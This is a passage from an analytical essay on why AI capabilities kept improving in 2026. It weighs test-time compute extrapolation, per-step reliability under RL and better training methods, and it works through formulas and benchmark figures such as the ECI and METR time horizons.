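Models may also have improved because they can use far more inference compute. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models by whether they keep improving when they think for longer than they did in training. A model whose chains of thought reached 100,000 tokens during RL may gain nothing from a million tokens later. Tillman thinks o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were like this. Tillman calls continued improvement past the training range compute extrapolation. Developers seem to have begun to master it only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

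To measure it, let $N$ be the compute per task below which 99% of the training compute was spent, and let $f(C)$ be the performance expected at compute $C$ if the trend below $N$ continued. The actual performance beyond $N$ is then

$$f(N) + p\,\big[f(C) - f(N)\big]$$

A $p$ of 0 means extra thinking doesn't help, and a $p$ of 1 means it helps as much as before. For example, suppose a model scores 50% at $N$ and had gained 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute. With 100 times the compute, it would score 50% if $p$ is 0, 60% if $p$ is 0.5, and 70% if $p$ is 1.

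Outsiders can't calculate $p$ because they don't know how much compute developers used on each training task, but OpenAI's Pro versions offer a hint. Their main advantage is more inference compute. *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher published by The Transcript Desk, describes this for GPT-5.5. On the ECI, the Pro version added 0.5 points for o3 and 0.3 for GPT-5, but 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Newer models seem to gain more from extra thinking, though the differences are within the margin of error.

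If longer thinking explains the progress of 2026, most of the gain should disappear when old and new models use the same amount of inference compute, and the cost of each task should rise quickly. A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes comparing how fast inference costs and time horizons double. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon doubled about every 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, down from every seven months. If costs doubled every two months, developers would be paying more and more for each hour of human work that a model can replace. Longer thinking could not explain the whole trend so easily if costs took seven months to double.

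Even this test does not fully separate the effects of inference compute and RL, because RL teaches a model how to use a long chain of thought. To separate them, a developer would need to test several checkpoints from one RL run, each at several fixed token limits.

### Better RL methods and tasks

RL may also have become more effective without using more compute. In the interview, OpenAI researcher Yann Dubois attributed progress in 2026 to greater reliability, AI use inside the company, and RL on realistic work as well as on problems with checkable answers.

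Reliability matters because errors accumulate over a long task. If a model completes each step correctly with probability $q$ and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing $n$ steps is $q^n$. At 99% per step, that chance falls to 50% after 69 steps. At 99.5%, it falls to 50% after 138 steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time. So a modest improvement in per-step accuracy from RL could produce a large change in time horizons or in scores on the Remote Labor Index.

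Better training tasks should bring the largest gains in the kinds of work that developers have newly added to training, and smaller gains elsewhere. WeirdML's steady trend fits that pattern. Better algorithms should help in all fields where developers use RL. In either case, a new recipe would beat an old one when both start from the same base model and use the same RL compute. Khatri and colleagues made such comparisons with small models, but no leading developer has published one for a 2026 model.

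Such improvements can also hide a falling return on compute. If better methods make each unit of RL compute $e$ times as effective, a score with a constant return $r$ rises by

$$r\,\big(\log_{10}(\text{increase in compute}) + \log_{10} e\big)$$

If a developer uses ten times as much RL compute and also makes it ten times as effective, the score rises by $2r$. Someone who knew only about the extra compute would conclude that a tenfold increase in compute raises the score by $2r$ rather than $r$.

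### What steady progress implies about RL

The ECI and the autumn benchmarks show that capability did not slow as feared, but they do not show that the return on RL compute held up. If Ivanov's split applied to the leading models, about half of their gain of 15 points a year, or roughly 7 points, would come from everything after pretraining. If growth in RL compute explained all 7 points, the return on each tenfold increase would depend on how fast that compute grew. With fourfold growth a year, the return would be about 12 points, nearly twice as much as between o1 and o3. With tenfold growth it would be 7 points, about the same as before, and with hundredfold growth it would be 3.5, about half. Any contribution from longer thinking, better methods or better tasks would lower all three figures.
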